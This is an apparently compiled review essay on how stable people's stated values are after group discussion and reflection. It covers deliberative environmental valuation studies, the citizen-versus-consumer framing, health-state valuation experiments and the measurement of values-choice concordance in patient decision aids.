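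These results are reassuring, but the test within groups compared the variance of offers in dollars, even though fishers in real groups offered 1.9 times as much on average. If discussion had simply multiplied every offer by 1.9, the variance would have grown 3.6 times without any change in how much people conformed. So if the real and artificial groups had the same variance, offers in the real groups would have been closer together relative to their size. Comparing the logarithms of the offers, as Vargas and Díaz did for the group averages, would have avoided this problem. The results also depend on only six real groups.

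Conformity can also make answers look stable when they aren't. A participant who remembers that her group settled on about £5 can repeat £5 a week later without having thought about geese. In a different group, she might have repeated £15. To detect this, researchers would have to put similar people in different groups and compare how much the groups' averages differ with how much individuals' answers change.

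### Fifty people in eight groups

Even mild influence within groups means that the participants provide less information than their number suggests. A standard formula gives the number of independent answers that a sample is worth:

effective sample = number of people / (1 + (people per group − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between groups. The goose study had 52 people in groups averaging 6.5. If ρ is 0.1, they provide as much information as 52 / 1.55, or about 34, independent people. If ρ is 0.3, the equivalent is about 20 people, and if everyone in a group gave the same answer, it would be eight.

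MacMillan and colleagues, like Lienhoop and MacMillan, compared their samples with ordinary t-tests, which treat every participant as independent. In the goose study, this assumption makes little difference to the comparison with the interviews, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the widely scattered interview answers. It matters more to an official who wants to use the average from the groups.

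The samples would be small even without this problem. Answers at the second goose meeting varied so much that estimating the average to within 10% either way would take about 1,400 people, or some 200 groups of seven. The market stall studies using contingent valuation that Bunse and colleagues reviewed had a median of 64 participants. Bunse and colleagues think holding enough juries to reach a large sample would be too expensive. MacMillan and colleagues suggest using small groups for other purposes, such as working out how far to adjust the results of a large survey.

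People who agree to attend a meeting may also differ from people who don't. Philip and MacMillan recruited participants by emailing organisations around Aberdeen to ask for volunteers for a study of wildlife management, which is likely to attract people who care about wildlife. In Colombia, the local fishers' association invited the group participants, whereas the researchers found the interviewees through personal contacts. Members who come to an association meeting may already be more willing to pay to protect the river, which could partly explain the higher offers in the groups. Vargas and Díaz found that fishers interviewed alone offered about the same as the general public, but that comparison leaves out the fishers who came to the meetings.

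Interviews have the same problem, though researchers rarely report it. In Iceland, 53 of the 82 people invited to the groups came, while 62 of the 191 people approached for interviews took part. Lienhoop and MacMillan argue that the payment for group members attracted people with little interest in the subject. If they are right, though, people in the two samples took part for different reasons.

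### Longer gaps and better reports

Bunse and colleagues reviewed 18 deliberative valuation studies published up to the end of 2013. None of the studies asked people for their valuations again a month or more after the discussions ended. When researchers spread the group sessions out, the gap between sessions was never more than seven days.

*Guidance for Deliberative Monetary Valuation Studies* (Schaafsma, Bartkowski and Lienhoop, 2018) sets out minimum requirements for valuation with discussion. Johnston and colleagues had already published recommendations for conventional surveys. The 2018 guidance covers how to run the discussion, ask for money values and analyse both, and summarises what researchers should report about reliability. It does not seem to have standardised practice. Five years later, Wanek and colleagues, who included two of the same authors, still found no agreed standards,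 and study designs varied widely even among researchers with the same purpose.

For their goose study, MacMillan and colleagues published a correlation, the share of people who changed their answers, and the standard errors, so a reader can estimate how many pounds individuals' answers shifted by. Philip and MacMillan published the averages for each project and the share of people who changed their mind about supporting it, but no correlation, so a reader can't make the same estimate for their 71 participants. To judge stability, a reader would also need to know which group each answer came from, how long people waited before answering again, whether they wrote or spoke their answers each time, and how much the answers of similar people changed over the same period without a discussion.

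## Answering as a citizen or as a consumer

The goose participant who gave a fair sum for everyone to pay might have named a different sum in an interview at home. Both answers could have been sincere and settled, because the participant would have been answering a different question each time. Discussion may change many answers in this way, by shifting people's idea of what the researcher is asking while their preferences stay the same.

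The philosopher Mark Sagoff distinguishes between answering as a citizen and answering as a consumer. In *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima*, he describes a conference in Lewiston, New York, a town near buried radioactive waste from the Manhattan Project, where parents spoke of their terror on learning that local children had leukaemia. If an interviewer asked one of these parents what she would pay to have the waste moved away from her house, she would answer as a consumer, saying what she wants for herself. If the interviewer asked whether a government should leave such waste beside any town, she would answer as a citizen, saying what she thinks the community should do. Sagoff (1998), in *Aggregation and Deliberation in Valuing Environmental Public-Goods*, treats people's judgements about policy as principled views, which differ from preferences about their own lives.

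A person interviewed at her front door, working out what her household can afford, is likely to answer as a consumer. In a group, she has to give reasons that other people might accept. Her enjoyment of watching geese gives her neighbour no reason to pay for them, but a duty to later generations might. Álvarez-Farizo, Gil and Howard, in *Impacts from restoration strategies*, argue that private interests rarely come up when a group discusses the common good, because they seem out of place, but that shared interests, such as those of local farmers, still do.

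### One person, two sums

Suppose a woman would pay £10 a year for the pleasure she gets from wild geese. She also thinks the country has a duty to protect them, and would support a tax of £40 a year on every household. An interviewer asks whether she would support a project to protect the geese at £25 a year. She thinks of her own enjoyment and says no. A month later, after a discussion about what people owe to their grandchildren, she says yes to the same question. The researcher records a reversal, although on both days she would have said £10 if asked about her own benefit and £40 if asked about the tax.

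On a retest, she should answer £10 again if the researcher asked about her own benefit, and £40 if the researcher asked what tax she would support. If the question left the role open, we have no more reason to treat one answer as the stable one than the other. The choice of role matters for policy. If a project for 100 households like hers cost £2,000 a year, or £20 each, their own benefits would add up to only £1,000. The project would fail a cost-benefit test that counts only those benefits, yet all 100 households would vote for the £20 tax.

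An economist could object that if she is prepared to pay £40 for the geese, then £40 is her willingness to pay, whatever her motive. This is a fair point, and it means the £10 measures something narrower than most surveys are meant to measure. But using the £40 creates a problem when the analyst adds up the answers. If part of the extra £30 reflects a wish that her neighbours should enjoy the geese, the total counts their enjoyment twice, once in their answers and again in hers.

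The same two sums could also come from someone with no civic feeling. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that what a person will contribute to a public good depends on what she expects others to contribute. A self-interested person might give £10 to a voluntary fund that she expects to achieve little, but back a £40 tax because it would make everyone pay and so raise enough to achieve the goal. Researchers comparing the two roles therefore have to keep the method of payment the same.

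### Fair prices and collective sums

A fair price is a third possible answer. If the woman divides the £2,000 cost by 100 households, she will say £20, and probably £20 again next month. Like an offer copied from a charity subscription, her answer is steady but doesn't show how much she values geese. MacMillan and colleagues saw this risk in the market stall and wanted moderators to steer participants away from it. Spash replies that such steering makes sense if the aim is a market-like price, but fits badly with bringing people together.

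Some researchers ask participants directly for a sum on behalf of society. In a study of Tillamook Bay in Oregon, which Spash reviews, Gregory and Wellman asked 89 local people, in groups of 8 to 12, which ways of managing the estuary were worth their cost to the public. They expected a question about personal payment to attract charitable donations. They reported the price range within which a majority supported each action, and deliberately avoided a precise figure. James and Blamey asked a jury of 13 in New South Wales how high a parks levy could go before the public would be no better off than without the programme. The jurors proposed two amounts and voted between them.

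The amount a group agrees on also depends on its decision rule. Howarth and Wilson, in *A Theoretical Approach to Deliberative Valuation*, conclude that groups which need their members' consent may arrive at values that differ systematically from the sum of individual values. Suppose three people would pay £5, £10 and £60 for a project, a total of £75. If all three must agree to pay equal shares, and none will pay more than his or her own figure, the group can raise only £15. The same people using the same rule might well reach £15 again, but much of that stability would come from the rule.

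### Experiments that change the role

The most direct test changes the role people answer in but not the choices they face. Álvarez-Farizo and Hanley (2006), in *Improving the Process of Valuing Non-Market Benefits*, did this by combining a citizens' jury with a choice experiment about improving water quality under a European Union law. They first ran an ordinary survey, then selected two groups of 12 people for three sessions, three or four days apart, keeping the form of the choices the same throughout.

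| Stage | Whose interests people were to consider | Who chose |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Their own | Each person |
| Session 1 | Their own | Each person |
| Session 2 | The community's, including future generations | Each person, in private |
| Session 3 | The group's, as a collective choice | The group, by majority vote, provided no member was unhappy |

The weights people gave to the improvements changed from stage to stage, except between Sessions 2 and 3. Raising the ecological state of the water to its highest level ranked fifth among the improvements in the survey and Session 1, but first in Session 3. The survey and Session 1 gave fairly similar results, which suggests that people answering an ordinary survey were mostly thinking of themselves. The match between Sessions 2 and 3 suggests that choosing for the community made more difference than voting as a group.

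In Session 2, cost had no significant effect on people's choices, so the researchers had no reliable estimate of its weight from which to calculate money values. People choosing for the community may have thought cost unimportant, or 24 people may have been too few to show its effect. Jurors in another study that Spash reviews, about restoring a floodplain in the Scottish Borders, also seemed to give economic criteria little importance. A citizen's preference could therefore be stable and still not give a money value.

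The experiment shows that people may choose differently when a researcher asks them to take a different role. It doesn't show that discussion alone would have led them to the same choices. By Session 2, participants had also had more time and had discussed what a good and fair state of the environment and the economy would be. The order of the sessions was fixed, and no comparison group kept answering for themselves.

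Álvarez-Farizo, Hanley and colleagues (2007), in *Choice modeling at the "market stall"*, again compared individual with collective choices about water quality. Values and preferences changed, but the change depended on the respondent's interests. This counts somewhat against the idea that people leave their interests behind when they choose as citizens. The idea could still be right, since people whose interests are further from the common good would have to change their preferences more.

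### Agreement as a sign of citizenship

In spring 2003, Álvarez-Farizo and colleagues held workshops with 25 people in Cumbria, in north-west England, and 17 in Zaragoza, Spain. They asked participants to imagine the clean-up after a nuclear accident and to choose between strategies that differed in cost and in their side effects on landscape, water, farm animals, historic buildings and daily life. Each group met twice for about three hours, five to seven days apart, with experts available. To encourage serious answers, the researchers told participants that their decisions would be binding. Each person faced 16 choices, each between two strategies with the option of choosing neither.

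The researchers took a fall in disagreement from one session to the next as evidence that people had moved from individual to community values. In Cumbria's first session, people differed significantly in how much weight they gave to landscape and to animal welfare. By the second, the difference over landscape was no longer significant. In Zaragoza, a difference over historic buildings also stopped being significant.

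Less disagreement is weak evidence that participants changed roles. Citizens often disagree about the public good, sometimes more bitterly than consumers disagree about what to buy. Participants could also have converged because they had heard the same facts or because they did not want to stand out. With groups this small, a difference can also stop being statistically significant without shrinking much. Álvarez-Farizo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of discussion from that of having more time to think.

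At the end, each group voted on the 16 choices. Cumbrian and Spanish preferences had differed clearly in the second session, with a test statistic of 112.6 against a threshold of 16.9, but after the vote the statistic was only 8.9. The test could easily have missed a difference as large as before, because the votes supplied only 32 choices, compared with 672 individual choices in the second session. The drop is therefore weak evidence that choosing collectively brought the two communities together. The researchers also urge caution because the experiment was so small.

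*Addressing awareness gaps in environmental valuation*, a study of shoreline management on the Inner Forth in Scotland, comes closer to separating the effects of learning from those of discussion. Preferences diverged after people learned about the shoreline, then converged after discussion on the two features that mattered most to them. Willingness to pay fell substantially. The result makes shared information a less likely cause of the convergence, but conformity would explain it as well as a shift towards answering as citizens.

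### Two uses of discussion

Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault or an achievement when people shift from answering as consumers to answering as citizens. In *Deliberative monetary valuation*, Lo and Spash (2013) identify two broad approaches in the field, preference economisation and preference moralisation. Researchers who economise preferences think surveys go wrong mainly because people haven't understood the question or thought it through, so they use discussion to help each person work out an individual trade-off between money and the good. Those who moralise preferences care more about political legitimacy. They appeal to community values and give priority to arguments about the public interest.

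Spash's earlier review gives an example of economising from Nigeria, where Urama and Hodge surveyed 108 people about the damage that irrigation does to soil, water, health and wildlife. Six months later, after five one-hour education sessions, they surveyed the same people again. About 10% had at first objected on ethical grounds to trading the environment for money, and most of them dropped their objections after the sessions. Urama and Hodge concluded that the objections came from a poor understanding of the trade-offs. Spash objects that the sessions fell short of free discussion because they spent five days reinforcing the case for action.

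In Iceland, five participants in Lienhoop and MacMillan's groups moved in the opposite direction. They had named a sum that would compensate them for the damage from the hydroelectric schemes, but after a week to think, they decided that no sum would be enough. Lienhoop and MacMillan had hoped the method would help people make the trade-off. Someone who wanted people to answer as citizens might see the five refusals as the most considered answers in the study.

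Each approach thus fixes in advance which answer counts as considered, and so which changes count as noise. Lo and Spash object that both approaches push people to converge on one form of value and leave too little room for others. They would let participants decide how much a money value should matter, in a discussion that might lead to an "agreement to pay".

Bartkowski and Lienhoop (2016), in *Beyond rationality, towards reasonableness*, propose a standard that doesn't require participants to pick a role. They take it from Sen, who calls people rational if their choices rest on reasons that survive their own scrutiny, and reasonable if they have also reasoned with others. A reasonable person need not give up her own interests, because Sen thinks both self-interested reasons and reasons of duty can survive impartial scrutiny. He also thinks people who reason well may still disagree. Bartkowski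 and Lienhoop infer that organisers should not force a group to agree on one sum, since agreement may come from conformity. They prefer to have people discuss the issue and then ask each person for a value. They would also invite some outsiders with no stake, who may notice reasons that local people overlook.

This is a sensible standard for the quality of a preference, but it gives little reason to expect stability. A single sum that mixes self-interest and duty in unknown proportions is hard to interpret, and even harder to compare with the same person's answer a month later. Bartkowski and Lienhoop accept that such sums may be an imprecise way for people to express themselves, more useful for starting a public debate than for settling one.

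### A change of role or a change of mind

Many people probably already hold both kinds of preference. The woman in the goose example already had a view about the £40 tax, and the discussion only brought it to mind. If so, discussion may not change anyone's preferences, and a good survey could get both answers by asking both questions. Bartkowski and Lienhoop similarly suggest asking people first what they would pay under present constraints, and then what they would pay if circumstances such as public institutions were different. They worry that two rounds might overburden participants. Their distinction is not quite Sagoff's, since a person could want different institutions for selfish reasons, but their approach also saves people from having to guess what the researcher means.

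To tell whether people have changed their minds or switched roles, researchers would need to ask them to answer as a citizen and as a consumer, both before and after the discussion. They would also need to ask the usual question, which doesn't specify a role. The table shows how the woman might answer.

| | Own benefit | Tax for everyone | Role left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | £10 | £40 | £10 |
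| After, if only her role has changed | £10 | £40 | £40 |
| After, if she has come to enjoy geese more | £20 | £50 | £20 |
| After, if she has come to think the duty is stronger | £10 | £60 | £10 |

Only her answer to the open question changes when she changes role, so a researcher who asked nothing else would mistakenly conclude that she now values geese four times as much. The researcher would also miss her change of mind about the duty, because her answer would still be £10.

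Asking people to answer for themselves and then for everyone may itself make their answers steadier, because they may notice the distinction for the first time. Researchers could check for this by asking some people only the open question. As in any test of deliberation, they would also need a comparison group that had no discussion.

Álvarez-Farizo and Hanley could have come close to this test by asking their 24 participants to choose for themselves again after Session 3. If the participants had put the ecological state of the water back in fifth place, the earlier change would have come from their change of role, whereas keeping it first would have meant they had changed their minds about what they wanted for themselves.

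## Health-state values after reflection and discussion

Most health interviews make the respondent's role clear by asking people to imagine their own lives in a particular state of health. But few people have ever had to choose between, say, ten years in pain and seven in perfect health. Karimi, Brazier and Paisley (2017), in *How do individuals value health states?*, asked 21 people to think aloud while they made such choices about states from the EQ-5D-5L, a widely used health questionnaire. It covers five dimensions (mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression), each at one of five levels.

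Participants drew on their own illnesses, their relatives' illnesses and documentaries to picture phrases such as "moderate problems in walking about". Thirteen mentioned treatment for the pain or anxiety, although the descriptions didn't offer any. One couldn't tell severe pain from extreme pain. Someone who assumes in June that drugs would control the pain, but doesn't think of drugs in July, will give the same state two different values.

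Economists usually assume that preferences are complete, meaning that a person given any two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Shiell, Seymour and colleagues (2000), in *Are preferences over health states complete?*, questioned whether this holds for health. They asked 42 people to value two health states twice, seven weeks apart. According to Stein, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting*, most gave stable answers, but a third changed theirs and suggested that the interview had made them think more deeply about their values. Unfamiliarity with the choices may not explain these changes. Ryan and San Miguel (2003), in *Revisiting the axiom of completeness in health care*, tested whether the assumption fails for goods that people are not used to choosing. In Stein and colleagues' summary, preferences for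 a bowel cancer screening test looked, if anything, more complete than preferences for a supermarket or a dentist.

### Reflecting alone

Karimi (2015), in *A mixed methods investigation of methods of valuing health*, reviewed ten studies in which researchers encouraged people to reflect on or discuss health states. In five, people reflected without a group. One of these was an experiment by Shiell, Hawe and Fletcher, who gave people a brief exercise in a booklet after the first interview. The booklet set out their answers, explained what these implied about the aspects of health they valued most, and asked whether they still agreed. Stein and colleagues report some evidence that people's answers varied less as they repeated the task, but no evidence that the booklet helped.

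In a 2004 study by Peacock and co-authors, about 365 people valued 11 health states. The researchers randomly chose 143 of them to do an exercise at home, which included valuing the worst health they had ever had and discussing the task with a relative or friend. Everyone valued the states again two or three weeks later. Some values changed significantly between the interviews, but the two groups' averages at the second interview differed by only about 0.02. Without the comparison group, the researchers might have attributed changes to the exercise that a second interview would have produced anyway.

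Other exercises ask people to consider how well they would adapt to difficult circumstances such as illness. In 2011, McTaggart-Cowan and co-authors played 90 people recordings of patients describing life with rheumatoid arthritis. The average value they gave severe arthritis rose from 0.25 to 0.42. However, the exercise gave people one-sided information as well as time to think. An exercise about adapting is unlikely to lower anyone's values, so the rise doesn't show what people would conclude if they reflected without being steered.

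### Thirteen meetings in Sheffield

The fullest test of group discussion with the time trade-off comes from Karimi, Brazier and Paisley (2019), in *The effect of reflection and deliberation on health state values*. In 2014 they held 13 meetings of two to seven people, each lasting about two hours. Of the 62 people who came, 57 completed the task correctly. A meeting went as follows:

1. Each person valued six health states alone, in a paper booklet.
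2. Each person filled in a second booklet about the six consequences of ill health that participants in the earlier interviews had mentioned most: activities, enjoyment, independence, relationships, dignity and being a burden. They scored every state from 0 to 100 on each consequence. They then gave the consequence that mattered most to them a weight of 100 and weighted the others against it.
3. After a break, the group discussed the second booklet for about 40 minutes. The facilitator stressed that they did not have to agree, and nobody saw anyone else's time trade-off values.
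4. Each person valued the six states again, without seeing their first answers.

The second booklet is a form of multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods that break a hard choice into separate criteria. Karimi and colleagues hoped it would help people use their general values to form a view of each health state.

The table shows how many of the 57 people raised, lowered or kept their value for each state. A negative value means that people on average considered the state worse than being dead.

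| Health state | Average before | Average after | Raised | Lowered | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate pain, moderate trouble walking | 0.75 | 0.76 | 24 | 15 | 18 |
| Moderate pain, moderate trouble with usual activities | 0.74 | 0.75 | 21 | 14 | 22 |
| Slight or moderate problems on all five dimensions | 0.64 | 0.62 | 19 | 23 | 15 |
| Severe anxiety or depression, moderate pain, moderate trouble with usual activities | 0.30 | 0.27 | 21 | 26 | 10 |
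| Severe disability, extreme anxiety or depression, moderate pain | 0.07 | 0.01 | 22 | 25 | 10 |
| Severe disability, extreme pain, moderate anxiety or depression | −0.02 | 0.02 | 23 | 22 | 12 |

On average, 75% of people changed their value for a state, and 72% of the changes were at least 0.1. Just over half of all answers therefore moved by at least that much within an afternoon. But 130 answers rose and 125 fell, no average moved by more than 0.06, and none of these shifts was statistically significant.

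People's views on whether a health state was better or worse than being dead were more stable than the exact values they gave it. Even for the two worst states, about 85% of people stayed on the same side of zero, the value assigned to being dead.

The average shifts were small, but the estimates are imprecise. Karimi calculated that it would take 351 people to reliably detect the fall from 0.07 to 0.01, which implies that individual changes for this state had a standard deviation of about 0.39. With 57 people, the true average change could be anywhere from a fall of 0.16 to a rise of 0.04. For the worst states, the study rules out a very large effect of the meetings but not a moderate one.

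The researchers recorded the discussions and counted 33 disagreements. Participants agreed to differ in 19 of them (58%), moved on without settling the matter in nine, and reached agreement in only five. For example, one person might say that friends would stand by you in illness, and another might reply that theirs had vanished. Karimi and colleagues concluded that participants mostly exchanged personal beliefs and did little to correct each other's mistakes. That seems reasonable when people are asked about their own lives, since they can learn little about their own friends from a stranger's experience.

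Some participants learned facts. One had assumed that doctors could control extreme pain and was dismayed to hear otherwise. But participants said they had changed their mind in only 11 comments, while 255 values changed. The researchers point out that people may not voice all their thoughts, so some of the other changes may reflect silent reconsideration, but many are probably noise. Participants expressed uncertainty 47 times, and one predicted that they would all give different numbers if they repeated the exercise the next day.

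### What the 75% can mean

The study had no comparison group, as Karimi acknowledges, so the 75% combines the effects of the discussion, the scoring booklet, practice from the first round and ordinary error. Suppose a second group had valued the states twice with two hours of unrelated activity in between. If 70% of their answers had changed, the scoring and discussion would have added only five percentage points, compared with 35 if 40% had changed.

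Karimi compared the Sheffield results with five ordinary retests, which involved no discussion and took place a week or more after the first test. The intraclass correlations in Sheffield ranged from 0.62 to 0.79 across the six states, while those in the retests were mostly between about 0.65 and 0.9. Karimi inferred that answers changed as much in the meetings as in a plain retest, or slightly more. The two Sheffield rounds were at most 100 minutes apart, which should have made earlier answers easier to remember, so he thought the meetings had probably prompted some of the changes.

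The inference is plausible but weak, because the studies used different methods. Most of the retests used physical props or a computer, and Karimi notes that booklets people complete unaided may be less reliable. The one retest that definitely used such booklets had a median of 0.66, similar to the Sheffield result.

The order of the questions also seems to have affected the answers. Some people valued a worse state above a better one. For the last seven meetings, Karimi swapped the positions of two states in the booklet, and these contradictions became less common. He suspected that people had given one state a lower value because it came right after a mild one.

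Even with a comparison group, the study could not have shown whether the second answers were more stable than the first, because participants valued the states only twice.

### Revising an answer or giving a new one

Other researchers have found far fewer changes after discussion, partly because of how they collected the second answer. Stein and colleagues recruited 15 people, who met five times over six months and valued 41 descriptions of health by the standard gamble. After each description, participants saw everyone's values, talked briefly, and could then revise their own. They changed only 16 of 441 answers, and no average changed significantly.

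Members of this panel valued the discussion, mainly because it reassured them about their answers and let them check that they had done the task properly. Some suggested that people concentrated because they expected to have to justify their answers. If so, expecting the discussion may have improved the first answers, and comparing answers from before and after the discussion would miss that benefit.

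In *Does the Process of Deliberation Change Individuals’ Health State Valuations?*, Robinson and Bryan (2013) had people value health states by person trade-off, discuss the results, and then change their answers if they wished. The research society ISPOR publicised the study in *Let’s Think for a Minute* (2013), which reported that 74% of participants changed their responses after discussion and that the researchers wanted a new approach to valuing health. The 74% is close to the 75% in Sheffield, but it counts people who changed at least one answer. According to Karimi, 28% of all answers in the study changed.

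| Study | How people gave their second answer | Answers that changed | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues | Could revise the first | 3.6% | No significant change |
| McIntosh and co-authors, Canada | Could revise the first | 16% | Five of 12 changed significantly |
| Robinson and Bryan | Could revise the first | 28% | Most fell |
| Karimi and colleagues | Valued the states afresh | 75% | No significant change |

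People who can revise their earlier answers, like the fishers in Colombia, have to decide to change something, and they may think it looks better to stand by what they said. This format probably understates how unsettled people are. People who answer afresh have to remember what they said to repeat it, so their answers mix changes of mind with slips.

The format also affects whether a change in the average is statistically significant. In the Canadian study, most people kept their answers, so the changes varied little and average shifts of about 0.03 were significant. In the Sheffield study, a shift of 0.06 was not significant. The two results therefore conflict much less than they seem to.

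In four of the five group studies that Karimi reviewed, average values fell after the group exercise. One of the four required each group to reach a consensus and another used repeated votes, which may partly explain the fall in those studies. In the other two, participants could see each other's values before revising their own, and may have moved towards the others' values.

### When the question concerns other people

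Robinson and Bryan got larger changes than Stein and colleagues, even though both let people revise their answers. The discussion in Robinson and Bryan's study let people reconsider what their person trade-off answers implied, which was that the health service should treat some patients in preference to others. Participants said that these implications, and talk about life with particular diseases, influenced them more than other people's numbers did. A time trade-off answer about one's own life has no such implications for other people.

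Damschroder and co-authors ran two experiments that fit this explanation. They asked people to reflect on how well they could adapt emotionally to difficult circumstances. The exercise raised health-state values significantly among 359 people who answered by person trade-off, but it made almost no difference among 1,117 people who used the time trade-off or the standard gamble.

Discussion also had an effect in a focus-group study by Dolan, Cookson and Ferguson, in which people made hypothetical decisions about which health care to buy. Stein and colleagues caution that such decisions involve many considerations that do not arise when people value a health state. Discussion may therefore change people's views on public priorities more readily than their personal health values, although none of the studies Karimi reviewed asked the same groups about both.

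The philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued that citizens should deliberate on how far a state of health limits what members of a society can pursue, and leave aside their private goals. *Reasoning in the valuation of health-related quality of life* (Gansen and Klinger, 2020) describes a pilot in which 34 students tried this at a one-day conference in Bremen, Germany, using the SF-6D, a questionnaire with six dimensions. Small groups rated the difference between levels of a dimension in words, from "no difference" to "extreme", and software turned the ratings into a scale from 0 to 1.

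The full meeting accepted the small groups' scales for every dimension except pain, but could not agree on how much each dimension should count. Some students wanted equal weights and others wanted more weight on pain and mental health. Others refused to choose between the dimensions at all, and one likened the task to choosing between plague and cholera. *MCDA-based deliberation to value health states*, another account of the pilot, suggests that the students' training in public health and decision making may have made ethical objections more prominent. Unlike averaging, a method that requires agreement may not produce a number. The conference also did not test stability, because its values came from groups and not from each student before and after discussion.

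### Where a steady average is enough

Health economists multiply the value of a state by the years spent in it to get quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health. Suppose a treatment costing £5,000 a year lifts people from the fifth state in the Sheffield table to the fourth. Using values from the first booklets, the gain is 0.30 − 0.07 = 0.23, or about £21,700 per QALY. Using values from the second, it is 0.27 − 0.01 = 0.26, or about £19,200. That difference would change few funding decisions, and Karimi and colleagues concluded that their results did not invalidate using ordinary interviews for this purpose.

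Decisions that depend on small gaps between states are more likely to change after discussion. The two worst states swapped ranks after the meetings. A drug that reduced extreme pain to moderate but raised anxiety from moderate to extreme would appear to provide a benefit of 0.09 a year based on the first answers, but slight harm based on the second.

Individual changes also need a large sample to cancel out. If changes for a severe state have a standard deviation of 0.39 and no overall direction, chance will typically move the average by 0.09 in a panel of 20 people and by 0.01 in a survey of 1,000. This noise is tolerable in a national value set but may not be in a small panel for a rare disease.

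Errors that most people share do not cancel out, however large the sample. If the public believes that doctors can control all pain, its average value for extreme pain will be too high, though it may be stable. The recordings of arthritis patients moved the average by 0.17, nearly three times the largest shift in Sheffield. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* points out that the EQ-5D gives the public little information about how health problems are likely to affect their lives. For public spending decisions, accurate information may therefore matter more than a longer discussion.

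For decisions about a single patient's treatment, Karimi judged individual values too unstable if a difference of 0.1 matters.

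## Whether patients' choices match their stated values

A patient choosing a treatment has no other people's answers to cancel out the noise in her own. Patient decision aids, such as booklets and websites, are meant to help her consider the choice carefully. According to Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, an aid must at least state the decision explicitly, give evidence about the benefits and harms of each option, and help patients work out what matters to them.

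Most patients with early breast cancer, for example, can choose between mastectomy, which removes the whole breast, and lumpectomy, which removes only the tumour and is usually followed by radiotherapy. Survival is the same either way. The options also differ in how the patient will look and how likely she is to have the cancer return in the breast or to need another operation. A decision aid would explain these differences, give the chance of each outcome, and include questions about how much each outcome matters to her.

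### Exercises for clarifying values

Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, distinguish implicit from explicit exercises for clarifying patients' values. An implicit exercise requires no response. A decision aid might describe radiotherapy in enough detail for a patient to imagine it, or encourage her to think about her priorities. An explicit exercise requires her to do something, such as fill in a worksheet or rank the outcomes. In *A targeted decision aid for the elderly*, for example, people considering bowel cancer screening sorted cards that counted for or against it, and the researchers added up the cards to get a score.

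Rating scales are the simplest explicit exercise, but they let people rate everything as important. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* describes a survey in which about 800 family practice patients rated what would matter to them in end-of-life care. Living as long as possible and being comfortable both had a median rating of 10 out of 10, although people often can't have both. The ratings also had little connection with the treatments the researchers expected patients to prefer.

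Trade-off tasks force people to give something up. One such task, adaptive conjoint analysis, is much like a choice experiment with one respondent. The patient rates or chooses between hypothetical treatments, and software picks later questions based on earlier answers. Van Til, Peay and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification* and found this method in 16, more than any other. In 18 of the 50, the exercise ended by showing patients which real options suited their answers, with phrases such as "your best match is".

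### Scoring one patient's choice

Values–choice concordance, which some researchers call values congruence, is whether the option a patient chooses fits what the patient says matters most. It is a form of internal consistency, so a patient whose stated values and choice reversed together every month would still score perfectly each time.

Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring decision quality*, surveyed 440 women who had been treated for early breast cancer. The women rated eight goals from 0 (not at all important) to 10 (extremely important). The researchers then fitted a statistical model that estimated each woman's probability of having had a mastectomy from her ratings and the stage of her disease. They counted her treatment as matching her goals if the probability was at least 0.5 and she had a mastectomy, or if it was lower and she had a lumpectomy.

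The table shows how this might work for one woman, using three goals and invented weights.

| | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the breast for peace of mind | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Avoiding radiation | 6 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Keeping the breast | 5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Starting value | | | −1.0 |
| Total | | | −0.1 |

The model turns a total *s* into a probability with the formula e^*s* / (1 + e^*s*), which gives 0.475 here. If she had a lumpectomy, her choice matches her stated values. But if she rates avoiding radiation at 7 a month later, her total rises to 0.2 and the probability to 0.55, so the same operation no longer matches.

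Changes of this size are common. Sepucha and colleagues resurveyed some of the women about four weeks later, and the retest reliability of five goals ranged from 0.64 to 0.87. If ratings have a standard deviation of three points and a reliability of 0.70, one woman's rating will typically change by about 2.3 points. Women with strong goals would still be scored the same way, but the choice of a woman near the middle could match her goals one month and not the next.

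Overall, 89% of the women had the treatment that the model predicted, but predicting lumpectomy for everyone, whatever their goals, would have been right for about 62%. The researchers also fitted the model to the same choices they then used it to assess. If surgeons had persuaded women who feared radiation to have lumpectomies, the model would have linked that fear to lumpectomy and classified those women's treatment as matching their goals. Sepucha and colleagues guarded against this by testing whether women with each goal had the treatment one would expect.

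Other studies set a cut-off on the exercise itself, and the result depends on where they put it. In the bowel screening study, all 23 people who scored +5 or more wanted screening, and none of the eight who scored −3 or less did. The other 12 scored between −1 and +3, and only three of them wanted screening. If any positive score counts as favouring screening, between 33 and 39 of the 43 people chose in line with their values, depending on which three of those 12 wanted it. If only scores above +3 count, 40 did.

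A third approach also tests what people know. The Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice counts a choice as informed only if the patient knows enough about the options and acts in line with her attitude to them. Reder and Kolip (2017), in *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?*, planned their German trial around the same elements of knowledge, attitude and uptake. Munro, Stacey and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing Treatments Congruent with Values*, examined 18 trials that measured concordance. Eight used the Multidimensional Measure, seven used various other methods, and three did not clearly explain their method.

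### Results from the trials

The latest Cochrane review of decision aids, by Stacey and colleagues, pools 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and covers 71 decisions. The trials compared aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing. The table gives the main results, with knowledge, the two feelings and regret on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Trials | Effect of decision aids | Certainty of evidence |
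|---|---|---|---|
| Informed choice that matches values | 21 | 1.75 times as likely (95% interval 1.44 to 2.13) | Moderate |
| Knowledge | 107 | 11.9 points higher | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 25 | 1.94 times as likely | High |
| Feeling uninformed | 58 | 10.0 points lower | High |
| Feeling unclear about one's values | 55 | 7.9 points lower | High |
| Regret | 22 | No significant difference | High |

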